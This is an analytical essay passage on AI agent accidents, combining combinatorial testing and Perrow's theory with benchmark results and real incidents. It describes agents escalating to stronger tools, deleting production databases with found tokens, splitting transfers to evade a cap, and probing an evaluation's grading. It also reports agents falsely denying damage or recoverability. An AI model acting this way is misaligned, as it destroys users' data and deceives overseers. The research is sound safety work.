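*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports how many conditions had to be present to trigger known software failures. Of the 109 medical device recalls in the United States with enough detail to analyse, only three involved failures that needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of the flaws. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than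 six. A small number of conditions was also enough to trigger the failures described in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Neither setting caused the failure on its own.

The number of conditions that must combine to cause a failure determines how much testing is enough. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations, too many to test. It has about 48 million combinations of four settings, and each test covers 4,845 of these because it fixes all 20 settings at once. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four, and one tool covers every pair with 180. If no failure needs more than four conditions, those 20,000 tests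 are in effect exhaustive. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* makes this case for combinations of up to six, but warns that no method guarantees finding every defect. NIST's *Our Research Program* cites thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all of which involved no more than six interacting variables.

These findings count against the idea that dangerous combinations are hopelessly numerous, but they measure something different from Perrow's interactions. A low flow rate is a normal setting, not a failure, and it exposes a single mistake in the program, whereas a system accident needs two or more failures, each of which may need several conditions of its own.

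Failures that need many conditions are also less likely to enter the records. If each condition independently holds in one use out of ten, a failure that needs two will appear once in a hundred uses, and a failure that needs seven will appear once in ten million. When it does appear, investigators may not be able to reproduce it. Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 233 lacked enough detail to count the conditions. Testing and use remove the easy faults first, so the remaining ones should need more conditions, according to 2019 slides from the Austrian research centre SBA Research. The 2004 data do not quite fit this, since failures in finished products were easier to trigger than failures in software still under development.

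Agents raise difficulties that medical devices do not. Kuhn and colleagues warned that their approach might work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, as an agent's does throughout. An agent may also respond differently to the same situation. If it takes a harmful step in one run out of a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

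Testers also can't save much work by introducing many faults at once. One test can usefully combine 20 unusual but valid settings, but with 20 broken systems the task just stops. For an agent with 40 systems, testers would have to break two or three at a time, which takes 780 tests for the pairs and 9,880 for the triples. At a minute each, these would take about a week on one copy of the systems. Repeating every test 3,000 times would take 32 million runs. Systems can also break in more than one way, and with ten kinds of fault in each, there are 78,000 pairs of faults and almost 10 million triples.

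A firm could realistically test pairs of common faults, and would probably find many dangerous combinations that now come as surprises. In the case of the wrong refunds, a tester who removed the price list and ran the billing program would see it fall back on last year's prices. A second test with the complaints agent running would show the refunds going out.

The harder problem is knowing what to vary, because somebody has to write the list of settings and values that combinatorial testing starts from. The clash of file names that stopped Wu's assistant from answering its user required only two conditions. A test of every pair would have caught it if the list had included the file names of the agent's notes, but nobody would have thought to include them.

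Engineers have methods for extending the list. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes analysing hazards before deployment by working back from a harm to the tool calls and data that could produce it. Limits on those calls and data are then enforced. An analyst who starts from "the firm pays out money it does not owe" has a reason to ask where the agent gets its prices, and may find the billing program's flaw without testing 9,880 triples. The same analyst would be much less likely to find the file name, because no one worried about missing replies would start by asking what the agent calls its notes.

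## Do agents use the extra authority they hold?

A permission that an agent never uses adds little to the risk of an accident, although someone who steals the agent's credential can still abuse it. Whether broad permissions cause accidents depends largely on how often agents use permissions their tasks do not require.

### How much authority goes unused?

Most accounts on cloud platforms hold far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that automatically test or publish code) had more access than they needed.

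The cloud figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. Abandoned accounts probably explain part of it, since over 60 per cent of accounts had used none of their permissions for 90 days. Microsoft was also promoting a product for managing permissions. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* gives a higher estimate from the security company Permiso, which found that users and roles used 5.3 per cent of their permissions in 2022. The exact percentage matters little, because cloud platforms offer over 40,000 permissions and no account needs most of them. Over half of the accounts in Microsoft's report had access to everything, which is more worrying, and Microsoft found the same in 2024.

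The GitHub figure comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022). *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could change the code as well as read it. GitHub gave workflows this access by default at the time, so the figure mostly reflects that default rather than developers' decisions.

These figures don't cover AI agents, but agents usually work through accounts and access rules that firms set up for people and ordinary programs. For example, a common type of GitHub access token gives a coding agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. An agent chooses its tools as it goes, so it could use needless write access that a workflow repeating the same steps every time might never use.

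### Stronger tools after a failure

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how agents choose between tools with more and less authority. They gave eleven models the 544 simulated tasks in the ToolPrivBench benchmark. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had modest permissions, and three had broader access or skipped safety checks. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager in the personnel records. The weaker tools followed the normal process, with its checks, notifications and audit log. One of the stronger tools wrote directly to the database, and another used a master credential to change every company directory.

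The weaker tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted the tasks in which the agent used a stronger tool before it had tried all three weaker ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

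Agents were more likely to choose a stronger tool after failures. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce premature use of stronger tools. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but that model's rate of using stronger tools too early rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. This is not very surprising, because these tasks contain no harmful requests.

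In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same tasks on eight models in October 2026. Each weaker tool failed the first time the agent called it and worked the second time, so one retry was always enough.

| Model | Stronger tool on first call | Stronger tool before trying every weaker one | Stronger tool at any point | Task completed |
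|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% |

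The researchers also tested the three smallest models with no failures. In these runs, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1 per cent of tasks and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1 per cent, so most of their use of stronger tools was a reaction to errors. Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same with and without failures, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist.

The five larger models were not included in this comparison, but their first calls came before anything had failed. They chose a stronger tool on at most 3.3 per cent of first calls, yet Kimi K2.5 used one at some point in 87.3 per cent of tasks. The exact rates depend on how researchers run the models. For example, Yang and colleagues had measured 55.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.9 per cent in this study.

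### Why escalation makes faults coincide

The simple count of coincidences assumed that faults are independent. When an agent responds to an error by using a more powerful tool, the second system is no more faulty than before, but the agent is more likely to use it when something else has already gone wrong.

Suppose a weaker tool fails in one task in 100, and the system behind the stronger tool has a hidden flaw that does damage in one use in 100. If the agent used the stronger tool in 6.1 per cent of tasks whether or not the weaker one had failed, both faults would occur in about 6 tasks per million. If a failure raises that share to 63.4 per cent, as in the tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, both occur in about 63 tasks per million. Yet the agent's overall use of the stronger tool rises only from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent, so someone watching the average would hardly notice.

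Stronger tools often bypass the checks that would catch a second fault. Suppose a refund agent gets a connection error when it looks up the price list, so it reads the prices directly from the billing database. If the database still holds last year's prices, which the normal lookup would have rejected, a brief network fault leads to wrong refunds.

Trying another route after an error is also ordinary problem-solving, and it helps when the other route is as safe as the one that failed. In ToolPrivBench the other route is less safe, but the stronger tools always worked and the benchmark did not simulate any damage. The results support one step in Perrow's argument, that a small failure can involve a second system, but they don't show how often the second system then fails too. The database experiment gives some support from real software, since some agents with restricted accounts used an administrator's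 credential they came across.

### Showing agents how strong their tools are

An agent may pick a stronger tool because it does not realise the tool is stronger. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description, giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a "cost" from 1 to 10. The agent was free to ignore the note. As a control, they also tried notes in the same format that gave only the tool's typical response time.

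The labels made agents try more of the weaker tools first. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks in which the agent switched to a stronger tool too early fell from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent. The notes about response time did not reduce this share on any model. But the labels mostly delayed the switch, since Qwen3.5-397B still used a stronger tool at some point in 73.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 77.2 per cent without labels. It typically tried each weaker tool once, got three errors and then switched, although a second call to any of them would have worked.

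An instruction to use the fewest permissions, and to retry at the same level after an error, did more to help agents complete tasks without stronger tools. Combined with the labels, it raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed this way from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent, the best result among the models that escalated often. Five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of tasks without a stronger tool, even under the most favourable condition.

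Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rates partly because, in most tasks, it tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It completed only 19.9 per cent of tasks. Stopping is safe, but a firm that wants the work done may switch to a less cautious agent. Caution need not reduce the number of tasks completed, however. The instruction alone raised Claude's completion rate to 32.0 per cent and cut its use of stronger tools from 7.9 to 2.0 per cent, because it encouraged the model to retry.

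### Overreach when nothing has failed

Vague requests can also lead agents to take more authority than they need. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. The models worked with "skills", written guides to a type of task that also limit what the agent may do. In one test, with 600 requests, the model had to choose the narrowest skill that would do the job. It failed on between 35.5 and 52.7 per cent of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill that was too broad. In the other test, with 1,543 requests, the model received a skill and had to choose tools within its limits. Between 43.8 and 61.2 per cent of the selections included a tool outside the smallest set that would do the job.

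These rates are much higher than the share of first calls that went to stronger tools in ToolPrivBench, but the tests differ. Li and colleagues counted any unnecessary tool as overreach, even one with few permissions, and the models named tools without running them. Many requests were also designed to tempt models to overreach, for instance because the broader tool needed fewer details. On those requests, the failure rate in choosing tools was 75.0 to 97.8 per cent. When requests made the required authority clear, models failed to choose the right skill only 3.3 to 16.7 per cent of the time. *FORTIS* is therefore better evidence that vague requests and convenient tools encourage overreach than of how often overreach happens in an office.

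Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, let agents act on files and then checked what they had changed. In one task, the user casually asked the agent to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. Because the agent had removed the junk, it would have passed a test that checked only whether it did what the user asked.

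The researchers ran 500 such tasks, none of which required the agent to exceed its authority. The table shows how often it did so, for three models in four coding agents.

| Coding agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The software around the model affected overreach more than the choice of model did. Sonnet 4.6 overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue. OpenHands also completed more tasks (74.8 per cent, against 69.9 per cent for Claude Code), although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. The scoring was somewhat too strict, since a person who rechecked 50 runs found that about a quarter of those marked as overreach were acceptable.

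In a smaller set of 76 tasks, removing a clear statement of what the user had authorised raised the rate of overreach from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and from zero to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6. With more varied tasks, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so the statement may matter much less in everyday use. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, but its method searched for tasks likely to provoke overreach.

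A model that respects a limit in its written replies may still break it once it can act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open-weight models on requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. When Llama 3.1 could only reply in writing, it never broke the rules. When it had a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 12 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the type of request. In one example, a model refused in writing to send $2,000, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice. Mistral 7B also broke the rules more often with the tool for some types of request, though up to 18 per cent of its written replies broke them too. Both models are too old to indicate current rates.

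### Do newer models do better?

The large differences between models in ToolPrivBench suggest that training can reduce overreach, but the models also differ in company, size and age. Successive models from the same company make a fairer comparison.

In *FORTIS*, the share of requests for which the model chose unnecessary tools rose from 43.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 47.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also gave a usable answer more often. Among usable answers, the share with unnecessary tools was almost the same, at 57 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 56 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 overreached more often in total because it attempted more of the work, not because it was more prone to overreach.

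Older models show a similar pattern with real tools. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents 356 risky tasks in an isolated copy of an office's systems. Some tasks involved users or colleagues with bad intentions, so the study covers more than overreach. A model judged each agent's behaviour from the record, and a script checked whether any damage had occurred. The study's rates cover only tasks in which the agent reached the risky step.

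| Model | Behaviour judged unsafe | Actual unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |

GPT-5 also reached the risky step more often than GPT-4o. Across all the tasks, both models behaved unsafely in roughly a third, but the share with an unsafe outcome rose from 18 per cent with GPT-4o to 34 per cent with GPT-5. This is probably because GPT-5 could finish harmful actions that GPT-4o only attempted. When the script had found damage, the judge was also more likely to rate a GPT-5 run as safe than a GPT-4o run, so part of the apparent improvement in behaviour may be a scoring error.

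More recent figures from Anthropic, reported by the news site Help Net Security in November 2026, show that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a test sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, down from 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Rates can be far lower in ordinary use than in tests that encourage misbehaviour. Anthropic found some kinds of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, and these actions were aimed at completing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own.

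### What a falling rate implies for severe accidents

If severe accidents happen only when an agent goes beyond its task, a fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in how often agents do so would make these accidents about 13 times rarer, if nothing else changes. But a firm that trusts the newer model more may offset this gain by giving the agent more tasks and wider permissions.

The fall in use may also be limited to tasks where nothing has failed. In the earlier example, the agent used the stronger tool in 6.7 per cent of all tasks, mostly when nothing had failed. Suppose better training cuts use in those trouble-free tasks by nine-tenths but does not change how the agent reacts to errors. Overall use then falls to 1.2 per cent, which looks like a great success, but the two faults still occur together in 63 tasks per million. Testers would have to report behaviour after a failure separately to detect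 the problem.

A test of ordinary size also cannot rule out rare accidents. When given both the labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 never used a stronger tool too early in 544 tasks, but its true rate of doing so could still be about one in 180. A firm whose agents carry out a million tasks a year would need to know about much rarer events.

An agent can cause an accident without exceeding its authority. The agent that sent out the wrong refunds needed access to the shared folder to tidy it and access to payments to settle complaints, and it used each permission for the task that required it.

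## Have deployed agents already had system accidents?

Agents have deleted several production databases, which hold the live data that a firm's customers use. The people affected by three of these deletions, at SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026, published accounts detailed enough to judge whether these were system accidents. In a system accident, failures that people could have handled individually interact in a way nobody anticipated.

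News reports of AI agent incidents can be inaccurate. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could open for each. They corrected the accounts of 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model, and found that two more conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

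The agents' explanations of their own actions are no more reliable. According to Fortune (2025), the agent at SaaStr wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and the agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken. The Daily WTF, a website about programming mistakes, argues that a language model cannot confess to anything because it produces plausible text from the conversation so far, which included the rules. In tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash did damage in 136 runs, and the agent's final message omitted or denied the damage in 77 of them.

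### Replit

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit, a platform where people describe what they want and an agent writes the software. After nine days of work the agent deleted the application's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. SaaStr's account describes four separate failures:

- The application had one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin's team had not realised.
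- The agent ran destructive commands after some queries returned nothing.
- Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing, but Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze.
- The agent told him afterwards that nobody could restore the data. It had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring earlier versions.

In Perrow's terms this was a component failure accident, because the first three failures combined in a way that any experienced developer would expect. Developers keep test data and live data apart so that a mistake during testing doesn't destroy live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the deletion "should never be possible", and within days the company began giving applications separate databases for test and live data.

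An experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues supports that reading. They rebuilt the incident as a software project with a declared code freeze, in which running the ordinary tests wipes the live records. They also built a copy in which the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs on the original project and in none of 15 runs on the copy. The agents wiped them through a routine step, since developers normally run the tests after fixing a bug. Codex and Claude Code, however, did no damage in six runs and asked for permission because of the freeze. The researchers also had to guess at part of the mechanism, because SaaStr's account does not mention tests.

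The fourth failure was less predictable. Replit could restore the database, but when Lemkin asked the agent, it said this was impossible. He tried the restoration anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches online courses in data engineering. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages in a "state file", and its "destroy" command deletes whatever is on the list.

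Grigorev (2026) recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that he added the new site to the set-up that ran his course platform to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised against it. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create them all again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the command and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

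While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched an archive containing the old state file from his other computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old file, which listed the course platform, replaced the new one. The agent then stopped deleting duplicates one at a time and ran "destroy" instead, on the grounds that Terraform should remove what it had created. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the file had changed, and he thought the reasoning was sound. The command deleted the platform's database, servers and network.

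| Failure | Likely result on its own |
|---|---|
| Two sites share one set-up | Each change needs more care |
| State file is missing from the new computer | Duplicates appear, and Grigorev spots them |
| Old state file replaces the new one | Someone has to delete the duplicates by hand |
| Agent uses "destroy" instead of deleting items singly | Only the duplicates go |
| Automatic backups vanish when the database does | None while the database exists |

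This closely resembles Perrow's pattern. Fetching the old state file was an attempt at repair, and "destroy" would have been reasonable to use before the file changed. The two steps caused harm only in combination, while a person and an agent were each working on the same problem without watching the other. Fortune (2026) named a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake alone produced only duplicates, which Grigorev had already caught.

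It is less clear whether anyone could have anticipated the combination. Terraform users know that "destroy" deletes whatever the state file lists, and Grigorev knows the program well enough to teach it. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with him, attributes the accident to "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions". But Terraform can list what a command will delete before running it, and that list would have included the course platform. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Grigorev could have seen the information he needed, but he let the agent run the commands with automatic approval and did not look at the list.

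Wang, Alam and colleagues had trouble reproducing this accident. In their reconstruction, two models working with an old state file deleted nothing in 12 runs. In a second version, set in a simulated cloud service, none of the models they tried did any harm, including older and weaker ones. The researchers suspect that reports leave out the earlier conversation and tool results that led the agent to the harmful command. That would fit an accident that depended on a particular sequence of events, though a reconstruction can also fail because it is inaccurate.

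Amazon had a copy of the database that did not appear in Grigorev's account. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his bill, and Amazon restored the copy 24 hours after the deletion. The platform held two and a half years of students' work, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and similar businesses. About 30 hours after the accident, its founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

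The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

| Failure | Likely result on its own |
|---|---|
| A credential does not match in staging | A developer corrects it |
| A token lies in a readable file | None until someone misuses it |
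| The token can delete volumes | None while it manages only web addresses |
| The agent deletes a volume without checking what it holds | Test data is lost, if the token works only in staging |
| Commands sent by programs delete at once, with no undo | None while scripts delete the right things |
| Backups disappear from view with the volume | None while the volume exists |

Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, but that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's writer tried the page and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. The danger Crane described was therefore real, because a token created for changing the live system's web addresses could still delete its database.

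Crane also believed that his recent backups were gone. The deletion had made them look unavailable, but Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data from them. Until then PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. The accident happened on a Friday, and the next morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. These records kept small businesses running as chance substitutes, which are a mark of loose coupling.

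Of the three accidents, this one most plausibly counts as a system accident. Several of the weaknesses were already known separately. According to Crane, Railway's users had asked for narrower tokens for years, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes the backups. But neither account mentions anyone who had realized that, together, these weaknesses could let a token for web addresses be used to delete a customer's database. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway had built a 48-hour undo into its website, but extended it to the older interface that programs used only after the accident.

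Kaya and colleagues point out, in introducing their database experiment, that in all three cases the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS the owners did not know this layer existed, and at SaaStr the agent denied that it did. The systems were less tightly coupled than their owners thought, but only because the provider had kept a copy, and a firm that runs its own servers has no such provider.

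### Negligence or system accident?

Many security practitioners think these accidents need no new theory. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* responds to the PocketOS accident with familiar advice, such as limiting tokens to one environment and one kind of action and keeping backups on separate storage. The Daily WTF compares firms that let agents act freely on live systems to motorcyclists who speed without a helmet. On this view, PocketOS left a key unsecured, did not read the documentation on its backups and stopped making backups elsewhere.

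An old precaution would probably have prevented all three accidents by denying the agents any credential that could change live systems, so that their mistakes destroyed test data instead. Wang, Alam and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use. This is a strong argument that the accidents were due to negligence, but PocketOS did not know that its token could change live systems, so it could not have followed the rule without first finding out what every stored token could do. At DataTalks.Club the agent's job was to change live systems, so Grigorev would have had to give each site its own account instead.

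A simple precaution could have prevented any system accident, because the accident needs all of its failures to happen. So the fact that one would have worked in these cases doesn't settle the question either. The Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the relief valve had closed, or if the light had shown the valve's real position. The choice between the two readings depends on whether the people involved could have known in advance which precaution was missing. The company behind Lemkin's platform should have known, because everyone in the trade does. Grigorev could have found out in a minute. PocketOS would have had to carefully audit another company's product.

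Perrow's later, stricter definition would exclude all three incidents, because it requires that everyone tried very hard to be safe. Grigorev was saving a few dollars a month, PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway, and Replit used the same database for development and live use. Under Perrow's original definition, PocketOS qualifies, DataTalks.Club is borderline, and Replit does not qualify.

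These accounts also came from people who had reasons to tell them as they did. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed the failures of two suppliers, which he said made the accident inevitable. Railway had a reason to mention that narrower tokens existed. Grigorev, who blamed himself, still described more separate failures than Fortune did. The number of failures someone finds in an accident depends partly on how closely they look and whom they want to hold responsible. The Daily WTF lists what PocketOS did wrong but calls the accident "a systemic failure" for which no single person, tool or supplier was to blame.

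Experiments offer some evidence that does not depend on anyone's account of what happened. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 runs in which an agent had done damage, returned each to the moment before the first harmful step, and let the same model choose again with one thing changed, such as removing the request for that step or adding a warning about the danger. In 118 runs, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more, and in 62 of these, two or more different changes each did so. Those 62 look like accidents that needed several conditions at once. But a missing warning is not a failure in Perrow's sense, and the researchers built each test around a single hazard, so the experiment could not show two hazards combining.

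One incident in their catalogue involved an interaction harder to foresee than one through a shared database. A user told an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, only to suggest which emails to delete. The inbox was long, so the software shortened the conversation to fit the model's limits. This removed the user's instruction, which had served as a safety rule, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. The accident required access to only one system, so unplanned interactions can occur without broad permissions.

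### Agents that look for another way

The agent at PocketOS found the token because it was looking for one. In Perrow's accidents, failures coincide by bad luck, but an agent that searches for tokens makes such a coincidence more likely. Suppose one stored token in 100 is dangerously powerful and a project contains 20 tokens. An agent that uses only the token for its task has a 1 per cent chance of holding a dangerous one. If it goes through all 20 after an error, it has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one.

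Two later episodes raise the same issue on a larger scale. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the evaluation graded them. No attacker directed them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

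These episodes only partly fit Perrow's theory. The barriers had gaps that their designers had not noticed, and the agents connected systems that nobody meant to connect, which is what Perrow means by an unplanned interaction. But in a system accident, repairing any one of the failures prevents the accident, whereas an agent working towards a goal may find another route when someone closes one. In the database experiment, some agents that could not delete the table deleted rows instead. Perrow's theory can explain why a route existed and why nobody saw it, but not why the agent kept looking. That tendency is closer to a single-component fault that is present in every task.

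Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that this tendency arises because language models are "plot extenders", which carry forward a plan already under way and cannot reconsider whether it still makes sense. A person whose credential does not work may stop and ask someone, whereas a plot extender would treat the failure as one more technical obstacle. If they are right, every agent has this weakness, and it will matter most after something else has gone wrong. But their claim is too strong as a prediction of behaviour, because Codex and Claude Code did stop and ask in the rebuilt Replit incident, whether or not they understood why.

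The argument over negligence has continued with these cases. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), most security practitioners blamed the Hugging Face break-in on companies that had not taken basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis in alignment, the effort to make models pursue what people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners about the cause, since known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. But they do not think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

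They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. If well-funded firms with expert staff leave out the basics, neglect is ordinary in the systems where agents work. Avoidable accidents will then keep happening, and normal accident theory will explain few of them, because it is about organisations that try very hard to be safe.

### What the Agent Incident Registry can show

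Three cases chosen because their victims wrote about them are little evidence of how common such accidents are. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to collect incidents specific to agents, *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

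The registry separates incidents that harmed a real person or organisation from demonstrations that harm was possible. Of the 487 records, 92 describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of these did real harm. People rarely report a mistake that did no damage, so this 95 per cent rate cannot be applied to all such failures. Only 38 of the 92 involve a generative AI system that itself took the action, and most of the others concern autonomous physical machines.

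Much of the harm that agents have done involved no attacker. In a catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations had no attacker. Safety tests often omit such failures. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found an attacker's instruction in every one.

Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative system took the action, the share with realised harm rises from 8 per cent for assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems.

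| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Observed attacks and failures | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Acts after approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The third column suggests that harm is more common in the records about more autonomous agents because of the types of record in each group, not because autonomy makes agents more dangerous. Some records describe observed attacks or failures, and the rest describe weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, which almost never involve real harm. Most records about assistants describe such weaknesses, while most about fully autonomous systems describe observed attacks or failures. Among the observed attacks and failures, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous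 systems. When the researchers gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares with realised harm were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, with no clear trend.

More basically, the registry cannot give failure rates because it contains no count of the tasks that went well. Suppose it listed 60 accidents with broadly permissioned agents and 20 with narrowly permissioned ones. If the first group had carried out six times as many tasks, its accident rate would be half that of the second. The records also depend on who publishes. The largest source is one researcher's website, and leaving it out raises the share of records that involve realised harm from 24 per cent of all 336 to 31 per cent of the remainder. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share to 40 per cent.

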